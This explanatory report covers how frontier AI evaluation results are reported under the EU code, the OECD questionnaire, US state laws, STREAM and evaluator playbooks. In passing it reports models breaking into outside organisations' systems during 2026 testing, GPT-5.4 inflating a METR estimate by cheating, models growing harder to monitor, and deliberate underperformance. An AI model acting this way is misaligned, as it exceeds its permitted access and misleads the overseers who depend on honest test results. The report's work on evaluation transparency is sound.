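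Several of these topics overlap with the Safety and Security Model Report. Point (g) covers evaluators' access, for example, and another part of Measure 7.3 covers security. The AI Office may have found the filed reports too thin, or it may have written to companies that hadn't signed the chapter and so hadn't filed one. The public accounts don't make clear which.

The best-known case concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models broke into outside organisations' systems during testing in the summer of 2026. Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a press report that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected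 the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, a subject that Measure 7.5 gives as an example of what a Safety and Security Model Report should cover.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that, by 6 December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and the incidents happened during tests.

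### What outsiders can see

The public has no right to read a Safety and Security Model Report. The AI Office must treat it as confidential, and the chapter does not require the office to publish the reports or even a list of those it has received. A company may choose to file through a public link, which would let anyone read the whole document.

Measure 10.2 requires companies to publish a summary, but only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The chapter doesn't explain when a summary is necessary or who decides, so in practice the company makes the first judgment. The summary has to include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards, but the company can remove anything that would weaken those safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary doesn't have to include scores, elicitation details or the random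 samples. If the model is similarly safe to an earlier one, or safer, the company doesn't have to publish a summary.

Outsiders therefore mostly read the system cards that companies publish anyway, without knowing how closely these match the filings. They can't check whether a company submitted its five samples or whether two companies described their elicitation in similar detail. Three civil society groups raise a related concern about the AI Office in an open letter that Uuk summarises. They argue that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results and other claims.

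The break-ins of summer 2026 show how little outsiders can see. A serious incident is one of the listed reasons to update a Safety and Security Model Report, if it seriously undermines the company's case that the risks are acceptable. OpenAI and Anthropic may have concluded that the break-ins did so and sent the AI Office updated reports with changelogs, or they may have concluded that their original justifications still held. Neither the chapter nor the Act requires anyone to tell the public which conclusion they reached.

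## The OECD questionnaire and the US state laws

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a voluntary questionnaire on how organisations manage AI risks. It publishes every submission in full, whereas outsiders cannot read what companies file with the AI Office. California and New York have laws about what developers must publish when they release a new model.

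The questionnaire comes from the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries launched in 2023. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, including identifying risks and reporting publicly. The OECD opened the questionnaire in February 2025 so that the G7 could monitor whether companies were following the code.

### Thirty-nine questions

The 2025 version, OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has seven sections. The sections on identifying risks, managing risks and governance have eight questions each. The other sections have five questions on transparency, two on how users can recognise AI-generated content, and four each on safety research and on benefits to society, such as support for digital literacy.

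The OECD questionnaire is a very loose template. Only one of its 39 questions has fixed answers, asking companies to tick yes or no on whether they use incident reports to help identify risks. The other 38 have a blank box with no units or recommended length.

The questions are also about the organisation rather than a particular model, so a company that releases five models in a year can submit one report for all of them. The question closest to evaluation results, in the transparency section, is whether the company's public documents include them. A company can answer it fully without giving any scores, as Anthropic did in 2025 by stating that its public documentation included everything on the OECD's list.

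Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, officials check that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links. They don't check whether the answers are true. The OECD can remove an organisation from its list for going more than a year without a new report or for giving inaccurate information, though someone would first have to notice the inaccuracy.

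As of the end of November, the OECD lists 25 submissions from 2025 and 35 from 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft submitted in both years. Google and Amazon took part in 2025, while Meta and xAI did not. Many participants are far from being frontier developers. The 2026 list includes the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school, which has now reported twice.

### Four answers on testing before release

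Question 1c is the most relevant to dangerous capability evaluations. In it, the OECD asks companies how they test whether a model or system is fit to leave the development stage, and gives red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) as an example. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic answered it in April 2025, each in a report titled *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). None gave a threshold there, so the thresholds in the table come from their answers to the previous two questions.

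| Company | Methods | Thresholds | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Human and automated red teaming; outside testers | "High" models need safeguards before release, "Critical" ones before further development | None; links to system cards |
| Google | Evaluations for known risks; internal, external and AI-assisted red teaming | "Critical Capability Levels", with an alert threshold that warns when a model may reach one | None |
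| Microsoft | Manual and automated red teaming; automated measurement | Low or medium risk: release with safeguards. High or critical: further review and safeguards first | None |
| Anthropic | Reference to its website | Reference to its website | Reference to its website |

OpenAI's answer has the most figures. More than 100 outside red teamers from 29 countries, who spoke 45 languages between them, tested GPT-4o before its launch. OpenAI also names outside organisations that tested its models, including the US and UK government institutes, METR and Apollo. The figures describe the effort that went into testing but not what the testers found. GPT-4o was 11 months old when OpenAI submitted the report.

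Google distinguishes evaluations, which mainly cover risks it already knows about, from red teaming, which can also find new ones. It gives four examples of what it tests frontier models for: self-proliferation (a model's ability to spread copies of itself), offensive hacking, harm to children and persuasion. Biological weapons are not among the examples. Google may have run such tests, but it doesn't report enough for a reader to compare its biology testing with OpenAI's. It also mentions the alert threshold without giving a value for any test.

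Microsoft explains its procedure best. Product teams usually red-team lower-risk models and products themselves, while a central team independent of them handles the high-risk ones. For measurement at scale, Microsoft uses one AI model to play a hostile user and another to grade the resulting conversations. It compares the AI grades with human ones, which is good practice, but doesn't report how often the two agree. The only measurements in its answer to question 1c are of how popular its red-teaming software is on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

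Anthropic answered 1c with one sentence referring readers to a section of its website, and it answered most of the other questions the same way. This saves work and avoids several slightly different accounts of the same policy, but the page can change. The current version of Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* discusses compliance with SB 53, a California law enacted five months after Anthropic submitted its answers in April 2025. A reader who wants to see what Anthropic was reporting then would have to look for an older copy in Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments Web Archive*.

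Readers can use these answers to compare some of the companies' practices. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, for example, all used outside testers, and all three had some level of capability or risk that triggered further safeguards. No company disclosed test results, so those can't be compared. The companies are only partly to blame, since the question covers only how they test. The OECD comes closer to asking for results in question 1e, where it asks whether companies use quantitative or qualitative metrics and "with what caveats", but it doesn't ask for the values. In its answer, Microsoft warned that many common benchmarks translate poorly to real-world settings.

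### The OECD's analysis and the 2026 revision

The OECD published its own analysis of the first 20 submissions, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, in September 2025. *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the main findings. Larger technology companies tended to pay more attention to risks to society as a whole and had more advanced evaluation methods. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Companies that sell to consumers published model or system cards, while those that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts.

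These findings rest on what companies reported doing. The OECD doesn't verify the answers, so "more advanced" may partly reflect longer descriptions written by larger policy teams. The OECD concedes that comparability between reports is "sometimes limited". Hersey was blunter in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (2025), a commentary for the trade publication MLex, and attributed the wide variance in the answers partly to the unstructured questionnaire.

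Participants asked for more structured answer options, a shared glossary and separate tracks for developers and for companies that only use AI. They strongly opposed any ranking of the reports because they thought it would penalise honesty and discourage companies from taking part. This concern has some merit, since a company that admits its red teamers found a serious flaw could rank below one that writes at length about its commitment to safety. But it applies much less to asking everyone for the same facts without scoring the answers.

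In an independent study, *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026), Bogen, Kerry and colleagues reviewed 24 submissions, surveyed people who work on AI and interviewed some of them. The submissions varied in length, from 9 to 60 pages, and in scope. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, one focused on specific models and ten mixed the two. Many described red teaming and safety evaluations, but they rarely included error rates or benchmark scores. Most didn't clearly separate current practices from planned ones.

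Bogen and colleagues also noticed that some of the companies under the most public scrutiny, which had ample resources to write detailed answers, gave less detail than others and relied on documents published elsewhere. Smaller organisations had fewer documents to link to, so more of them answered in the questionnaire itself. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies answer there even if they have to copy and paste, and that the OECD mix open questions with structured ones and add some quantitative measures. They also warn that asking for too much detail could drive away small companies.

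The OECD launched version 2.0 in May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. According to OECD (2026), the new version has a simpler, more structured format and takes account of newer technology such as AI agents. It also separates model developers, application developers and deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use) so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. This should fix one cause of the mismatched answers, since a school and a frontier developer no longer have to work through the same list. The announced changes don't include fields for scores, elicitation or baselines.

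The main aim of the revision was to bring in more organisations, especially small ones. More than 50 pledged to report, including Amazon and Mistral AI, but neither of these two appeared on the 2026 list by the end of November. In its press release, OECD (2026) says participants provide "comparable information on their AI practices". Because this information is about practices, readers who want to compare models still have to go to the models' system cards.

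### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heavier duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Unlike the OECD questionnaire, it is compulsory and requires reporting on each model. A developer must publish a transparency report on its website by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of an existing one.

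Every frontier developer has to include seven basic items: its website, a way for people to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Several of these match fields in the EU's Model Documentation Form. Large developers must add summaries of four more things:

- their assessments of catastrophic risk from the model;
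- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
- the other steps they took to follow their own published safety framework.

Catastrophic risk here means roughly a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The ways a model could do this include helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and evading its developer's control.

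This list of required contents is much shorter than the EU's, and the law doesn't define how detailed a summary must be. Suppose the imaginary company Alder writes that it tested its model for biological and cyber risks, that the model stayed below Alder's thresholds for both, and that one outside firm tested it for a week. That single sentence would address the assessments, the results and the outside evaluators. A regulator might consider it too thin, but the law doesn't require Alder to give a score, a number of attempts or a human baseline. The law also doesn't require outside evaluation of each model. If nobody outside Alder took part, Alder can just report that, whereas under the EU's safety chapter it would have to justify it.

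Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This rule is sensible because it lets readers know that something is missing. But it probably has little effect on how evaluation results are reported, because a developer that only has to publish a summary can leave out the number of attempts without redacting anything, and so doesn't have to explain the omission.

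California's law does not prescribe a form for transparency reports, and it expressly accepts a system card or model card that contains the required information. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. This liability gives readers a reason to trust a Californian transparency report more than an answer to the OECD questionnaire, even when the wording is identical.

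### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's version, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The amended law follows SB 53 on the published framework, the transparency report and redactions, so a large developer should be able to use one document for both states.

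The bill that the legislature originally passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. Developers would have kept these records rather than published them, but the standard was far more exact than "summary". Birch, for example, would have had to record its ten attempts at each question, since nobody could repeat the test without knowing about them. The requirement seems to have been dropped when the amendments replaced the original text with language modelled on SB 53.

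New York's law goes further than California's SB 53 in some ways. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents under SB 53, and it creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The office can make rules, so it could conceivably add the format that the statute lacks.

Both laws have opponents in Washington. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and only Congress or the courts could override these two.

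### METR's sample framework

The EU's safety chapter, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all require companies to write a safety framework, a standing policy on how they will assess and limit risks from their models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has written a sample framework that a company could adapt for more than one of these regimes. The sample is in the public domain (METR, 2025) and comes as a PDF and an editable Word file, with example wording in some places and placeholders in others.

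An early version of the sample followed the third draft of the EU Code of Practice, and METR later updated it for the final code and drew on SB 53 as well. The European influence shows in the headings, which include "Risk acceptance determination", "Similarly safe or safer models" and "Estimated timelines to higher tiers". The sample also has a part on evaluation standards, with headings for qualified teams, adequate resources, the choice of suitable tests and rigorous conduct. One document can serve several laws because their requirements overlap so much. Under both the EU code and SB 53, a company has to explain how it defines dangerous levels of capability, what safeguards it applies and how it protects its model weights.

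The sample is a template for the policy, not for the report on a particular model. It could indirectly make reports more alike, because SB 53 ties the transparency report to the assessments the developer carries out under its framework. If Alder and Birch both adopted METR's headings, they would probably assess similar things and write them up in a similar order, though they could still choose different tests and thresholds. METR cautions that the sample does not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework.

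A company may also keep its legal compliance documents separate from its own safety policy. Anthropic, for example, now has a framework for complying with SB 53 and other regulation alongside its older Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary and reflects what the company thinks best practice should be. A template built around legal requirements would fit the compliance framework much better than the voluntary policy.

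### The federal accord

These reporting duties have no federal equivalent. In September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December that they had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards would follow by 31 January 2027. Those standards cover internal controls, the checks a company runs on itself, and the published description does not extend them to the format of model reports. Auditors may well want uniform records, but under the accord as announced, a company could pass its audit and still write its system cards in any format.

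## STREAM: a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks

STREAM covers many details that the OECD questionnaire and the state laws leave open, such as how many questions a test had, who marked the answers and how long the human experts had. The name is short for A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. McCaslin and colleagues published it in August 2025. The eight authors include researchers from GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and Stanford University. (The Stanford author, Rishi Bommasani, also co-led the working group behind the EU's transparency chapter.)

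The three lead authors each expanded an earlier checklist written by a team member. They then merged their drafts and revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. Five people used a near-final version to grade two real model reports, and the authors clarified the wording in response to their feedback. The authors don't report how closely the five graders agreed.

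STREAM applies to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A developer gets credit only for what it includes in the model report. For example, the report loses marks for its baseline if the experts' scores appear only in the paper that introduced the benchmark. The developer therefore has to copy some information, but readers get the evidence in one place.

### The six categories

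The 28 criteria fall into six categories. The three on threat relevance connect a test to a way of causing harm. The developer names the kind of attacker (a novice, for example), the kind of chemical or biological agent and the ability that would help. It also reports which scores would show that the model has or lacks that ability, and gives a sample question and answer. Without these details, readers couldn't interpret a score of 40% on a virology test from Alder, the imaginary company from earlier examples. The score is good evidence that the model lacks expert skill if students find the questions easy, but it may already be worrying if most specialists fail them.

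STREAM has nine criteria for test construction and grading. Three apply to every test and cover the number of questions, the answer format, and how the marking scheme was written and checked. The answer format matters because a model that guesses on a multiple-choice test with four options will score about 25%, so 40% on such a test means much less than 40% on open questions. Checking the marking scheme matters because mistakes in it can lower the scores of even very good models, which readers might mistake for a limit on the models' ability.

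The other six criteria form two branches for tests with open answers. If people marked the answers, the report should cover their qualifications, whether they knew which answers came from a model, and how often they agreed. If a model did the marking, the report should identify it, because automated graders can favour answers from their own model family. It should also give a sample of the grader's instructions and say whether anyone compared its marks with human ones. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends checking automated marks against human judgment on a representative sample. STREAM doesn't require this check, and a developer that skipped it can still earn full credit by saying so and briefly explaining why.

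The three elicitation criteria help a reader judge whether a low score reflects a weak model or inadequate testing. They cover the model version, the active safeguards and any attempts to bypass them, and the methods used to get the best performance. For these methods, developers must describe at least the prompting, the number of attempts, the tools and the scaffolding. OpenAI's phrase "scaffolding and prompting where relevant" would not be enough on its own. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing the model both with and without safeguards, partly because the results can be surprising. On two chemical and biological tests of OpenAI's o1, the version with safeguards scored higher.

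Model performance also has three criteria: the score, its uncertainty and the results under other test conditions. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* illustrates why uncertainty matters. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

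STREAM doesn't specify which kind of uncertainty to report, though. When SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported 52.0% ± 0.3% on 322 virology questions, averaged over at least ten runs. Such a narrow margin must mostly reflect variation between runs on the same questions. A margin that also accounted for the choice of questions, as in the Canadian example, would be about ±5 percentage points.

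The baseline category has three criteria for tests with human scores and two for tests without them. For tests with human scores, the report should give the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, their results, and their working conditions. Tired or badly paid experts may do poorly and make a model look more dangerous than it is. How much of the test each person took also matters. On another SecureBio test, GPT-5.5 beat every expert except one, who had answered only two questions.

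If a report has no human scores, the developer explains why and provides another reference point, such as a panel's judgment of which scores would be worrying or an earlier model's results. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparisons with earlier models can have a ratcheting effect, in which each model looks only slightly more capable than the last while capabilities reach a dangerous level.

The last five criteria cover interpretation, and a developer can meet them once for all its tests instead of separately for each. To meet them, the developer states its conclusion about the model's risk and which evidence mattered most. It also reports what results would have led to a higher risk rating, and whether it recorded this in advance with a credible outsider. Without knowing what results would have raised the rating, readers can't tell whether any plausible score would have changed the decision.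 The remaining criteria concern how performance might improve in the next few months, how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

Because of the branches, no more than 23 criteria apply to a test that has a single kind of marker:

| | With human baseline | Without human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 20 | 19 |
| Open answers | 23 | 22 |

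### Scoring

Each criterion has a list of minimum elements and a list of further elements for full credit. A report earns no points if any minimum element is missing, half a point if it includes them all, and a full point if it also includes all or most of the further elements. For the experts' working conditions, the minimum elements are how long they had and what resources they could use. A report that gives the time limit, the pay and the average time per question but doesn't mention internet access scores zero on that criterion.

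The overall standard is also strict. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every applicable criterion. They added half points to recognise incomplete efforts made in good faith. All criteria carry the same weight, so a developer gains as much from stating the number of questions as from describing its elicitation in detail. A total score can therefore hide which gaps matter most.

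The lists reduce the need for judgment but don't remove it. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, graded three companies' reports and found gaps in all of them. For most tests, two of the researchers graded separately, and then all three met to settle disagreements, occasionally by majority vote. They sent their marks to the companies for comment. They acknowledge that reasonable people could give different marks using the same lists. Some elements apply only "where applicable", and a grader often can't tell whether they do. For example, if Alder recruited all its experts from one laboratory and didn't mention it, nobody outside would notice.

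### One result, written twice

Suppose Alder has written its own test, LabRescue, and its model report contains a single sentence about it:

> Alder 4 scored 58% on LabRescue, our test of laboratory troubleshooting, compared with an expert average of 47%.

An entry that follows STREAM would be much longer:

> LabRescue tests whether a model can work out why a laboratory procedure failed. It relates to our novice scenario, in which one person or a small group with little training tries to produce a known virus. Experts told us that failed experiments stop most beginners. The questions describe each problem in writing, whereas a novice would have to notice it at the bench. Before testing, we decided that a score below 30%, the average for biology undergraduates, would be strong evidence that a model lacks this ability. A higher score would prove little on its own. A typical question is: "A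 DNA test is positive for a tube that should contain no DNA. What went wrong, and what should the student change?" A correct answer is: "Something contaminated the chemicals. Replace them and prepare the tubes in a clean area." The model answered this question correctly in six of ten runs. We gave the model all 120 short-answer questions. An answer earns one point if it gives both the cause and the correction, and a refusal counts as wrong. Three Alder virologists with doctorates wrote the questions and a list of acceptable answers. Two outside virologists checked them, and we dropped six questions on which they disagreed. An unmodified copy of our older model, Alder 3, compared each answer with the list three times, and we used the majority verdict. Its instruction was: "Does this answer give a listed cause and a listed correction? Reply yes or no." On a random sample of 200 answers, its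 agreement with two virologists with doctorates was high (Cohen's kappa 0.84). We tested Alder 4-release, which is identical to the public model and has refusal training and a content filter, and Alder 4-raw, which has neither. We didn't try to bypass the safeguards because Alder 4-raw shows what the model can do without them. The model had one attempt per question, with no tools, scaffolding or fine-tuning, a limit of 16,000 tokens and a temperature of 1. We tried five prompts on practice questions and kept the best: "Find the most likely error and explain how to correct it." Over ten full runs, Alder 4-raw had a mean score of 58% (95% confidence interval 51–65%). Alder 4-release scored 54% because it refused about nine questions per run. With web search, Alder 4-raw scored 63%, our highest result under any condition. We searched the training data for the questions and found none. For comparison,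 fifteen virologists with doctorates, recruited through mailing lists at two universities, each answered a random 40 of the questions. Their mean score was 47% (95% confidence interval 40–54%). They had four hours, spent about five minutes on each question, and could search the web but not use AI. We paid them $150 an hour plus a bonus for scores above 50%.

(Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 as the maximum. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's answers are.)

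LabRescue has open answers, a model as the marker and a human baseline, so 18 criteria apply before the five on interpretation, which Alder would cover elsewhere in its report. The marks would be roughly as follows:

| Category | Criteria | One sentence | Full entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Test construction and grading | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Elicitation | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Model performance | 3 | 1 | 3 |
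| Baseline | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Total | 18 | 1.5 | 18 |

The single sentence earns one point for stating the model's score clearly, but only half a point for the experts' average because it gives no measure of uncertainty. It earns no points for mentioning troubleshooting because it doesn't specify the attacker or the kind of agent.

The full entry also changes how a reader would interpret the result. The experts could search the web but the model couldn't in the main runs, so the fairer comparison is 63% for the model against 47% for the experts. This puts the model 16 points ahead, rather than the 11 suggested by the single sentence.

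### The template and attestation

McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template to make such entries quicker to write. The developer fills in the first part once per report, giving the threat scenarios, model versions, usual elicitation methods and conclusions. It fills in the second part for each test, noting only differences from the usual methods. An outside evaluator that ran a test can fill in the parts it knows best.

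The template consists mostly of half-written sentences. Some blanks only require a choice, such as whether the tested version "was" or "was not" identical to the released one. Others take a number, such as the number of questions or full runs. But many require a "brief justification" or a brief description, so they are as open as any other free-text field. The template is optional, and developers can change it.

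Even a fully completed template might not earn full marks, because it has no blank for two of the elements the grading lists include for full credit. These are how long the experts spent on a typical question and whether the developer checked its training data for the test questions.

Developers can get full marks without publishing hazardous details. They can remove the dangerous parts of a sample question. McCaslin and colleagues' own sample hides the pathogen and the laboratory steps but gives their approximate length, so a reader can see that a good answer needs about 1,000 words of technical detail. For other details, such as methods of bypassing safeguards, a developer can use an attestation from an independent party, such as a government institute, and a grader then treats the missing element as present. McCaslin and colleagues mark the criteria where they expect publication to be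 hazardous, but developers can use attestation for any detail they reasonably believe would be harmful to publish.

The value of an attestation depends on what the independent party confirms. If an institute states only that it received Alder's prompts, readers know that the prompts exist but not whether they were good. McCaslin and colleagues want attestations about elicitation to cover how rigorous the work was, and Reed and colleagues suggest that the independent party verify that it followed best practice. Such attestations are much more useful, but they require an institute with the time and expertise to check.

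### What version 1 leaves out

The marks cover only the reporting, so McCaslin and colleagues warn against using them to judge whether a model is safe. Version 1 also excludes red teaming and uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with and without a model's help. This is a large gap. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's in the model cards it studied. Epoch AI counts only automatically graded questions with fixed answers as benchmarks, so STREAM would cover somewhat more than these shares. Uplift studies are also becoming more important as models approach the top scores on many benchmarks.

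McCaslin and colleagues offer provisional advice on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them, but no criteria for grading reports. These studies have some problems that benchmarks don't. Participants who are supposed to work without AI might use it at home, and one person who contaminates shared laboratory equipment can ruin another's results. Participants with access to a model may not realise that they can show it photographs of a failed experiment. McCaslin and colleagues advise reporting the participants' experience with AI, any training they received and the steps taken to prevent cheating.

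### Adoption by late 2026

McCaslin and colleagues expected to update STREAM and thought it would be fairly easy to extend to areas such as cybersecurity. As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have published a second version or an extension, and no frontier developer appears to have publicly committed to following STREAM.

Two of STREAM's authors worked at SecureBio when they wrote it, but SecureBio's published practices are based on AEF-1, a standard it developed with other evaluators, and don't mention STREAM. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 still contains much of what STREAM requires, including the number of virology questions, the number of runs, the refusals and the fact that OpenAI had switched off its biological content filter.

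In similar government guidance, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada advises evaluators to report their methods, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty in their results, and how much humans checked the automated grading. It also advises them to withhold details that could help an attacker. It refers readers to a US government template and to guidance from the US standards agency NIST, but not to STREAM. Many of STREAM's items are therefore becoming common advice, but as general principles, without the lists that readers would need to grade a report.

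## Reporting formats from developers, external evaluators and government institutes

Developers, outside evaluators and government institutes have also proposed reporting guidance, mostly as lists of what a report should contain. They largely agree on what a reader needs to know about a test, but disagree about how much of that information to publish.

### Three tiers for biological evaluations

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) sorts information by who should see it. The tiers cover benchmarks, red teaming and uplift studies, and reflect early thinking among the forum's member companies.

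| Recipients | Information |
|---|---|
| The public | Research question; scientific domain; outline of the methods; full methods and results for public benchmarks; participants' backgrounds; models tested\*; sample tasks\*; method of analysis\*; main findings\*; limitations |
| Trusted networks | Full threat scenarios\*; detailed methods; detailed interpretation of results\*; elicitation methods\* |
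| Private disclosure | Specific weaknesses of a model\*; training data; private test sets |

An asterisk means the right tier can depend on the results. Trusted networks include government agencies, vetted researchers and other AI developers. Private disclosure is for those who have to deal with the risk, such as the model's developer and sometimes a government agency.

The forum bases this division on two hazards. An information hazard arises when published details, such as a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, help somebody cause harm. An attention hazard arises when a report points attackers towards an idea or a weak model that they might otherwise have overlooked. The forum therefore recommends sharing information more widely only when there is high confidence that doing so will create neither hazard. Developers may share a specific weakness more widely once they have fixed it,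 or after a set period such as 12 months.

For outside readers, the biggest omission from the public tier is information about elicitation. Many of the experts the forum consulted wanted developers to publish it, but there was too little agreement to include it. The forum suggests that developers might still publish the hours they spent on elicitation or general principles such as tool use. OpenAI's brief remark about elicitation in Astra's card would be consistent with that advice, but STREAM would require the details or an attestation.

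The tiers also make a short report hard to interpret. If a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer may choose to publish little more than the overall risk level. But the forum doesn't ask developers to mark what they have left out, so readers can't tell whether the results were alarming or the developer just wrote very little.

Some experts told the forum that developers should publish more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. This seems right to readers who are cautious about methods, since such a report contains less sensitive information and needs more checking. A low score can result from weak elicitation as well as from a weak model.

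### OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) mainly covers agents, models that use tools and work through a task in many steps. Their scores depend heavily on the harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and retry rules around the model. OpenAI wants each report to state which of three kinds of claim the test supports and to give evidence suited to that kind of claim.

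| Claim | Suitable setup | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do a task at its best | The strongest credible harness, tools and budget | The setup, effort and cost, and why the setup is credible |
| One model outperforms another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses | All of these conditions and their known limitations |
| The safeguards can withstand an attack | The strongest credible attack for the relevant kind of attacker | The safeguards tested, the attack strategy, the harness and the effort allowed |

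Stating the claim matters because the best setup for one purpose can be wrong for another. If Alder and Birch each tune a harness to their own model, each may get a good estimate of what its model can do, but the difference between the scores partly reflects the harnesses.

The token budget can matter as much as the harness. OpenAI cites a test of hacking ability by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Scores were still rising at the highest budget, so even the best score was only a lower bound on the model's ability. OpenAI also recommends considering the expected cost of a success. A low success rate is much less reassuring when repeated attempts are affordable. For example, if a model breaks into a test network in 2% of attempts, at $40 per attempt, an attacker would need 50 attempts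 on average, or about $2,000, to succeed.

Evaluators should also report how they checked for cheating, refusals, test questions in the training data, faulty tasks and deliberate underperformance. These checks can change a result substantially. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, the model at first seemed able to complete tasks that take people about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about six hours once METR stopped counting successes achieved by cheating.

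OpenAI's final list for future standards has six items: the claim, the test's content, the system tested, the budget, the elicitation and the validity checks. It allows exceptions for security and confidentiality, and doesn't mention statistical uncertainty or human baselines. The list is for outside evaluators' reports on agents, so it doesn't formally apply to OpenAI's own biology tests. Still, Astra's card, which OpenAI published a few months later, doesn't give the number of attempts on TroubleshootingBench, and that number matters as much on a question-and-answer test as on a test of agents.

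OpenAI also suggests its own open-source coding agent, Codex CLI, as a possible shared harness for comparing different companies' models. Codex CLI may suit OpenAI's models better than others, so a report that uses it should at least name it.

### AEF-1 and the evaluator's independence

AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include SecureBio. Much of it concerns the relationship between an outside evaluator and the developer. As SecureBio applies it, a public report includes:

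- the tests it ran, with the software, tools and settings, and the results;
- the model versions it could use and for how long;
- whether limited access affected its judgment of the risk;
- any funding for the work, or the lack of it, and other conflicts of interest;
- whether redactions materially affect the conclusions.

These items would make a sentence such as "one outside firm tested the model for a week" much more useful by telling readers whether the firm had access to a version without safety filters and whether it considered a week long enough.

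Developers see SecureBio's report before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal, but they can't remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also withholds hazardous material. It states the effect of redactions, which readers don't learn from the Frontier Model Forum's tiers, but readers still have to trust SecureBio's judgment.

SecureBio keeps some of its test questions entirely private. It regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on the rest, since a large gap could mean that a developer has trained on the questions it has seen. It doesn't give developers the solutions to the other questions in its private tests, and it reports only overall scores so that developers can't work out which tasks to improve on.

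### NIST's draft guidance

NIST published the draft guidance NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guidance as voluntary and mainly for technical staff who test AI systems. The last of the draft's three parts covers analysis and reporting.

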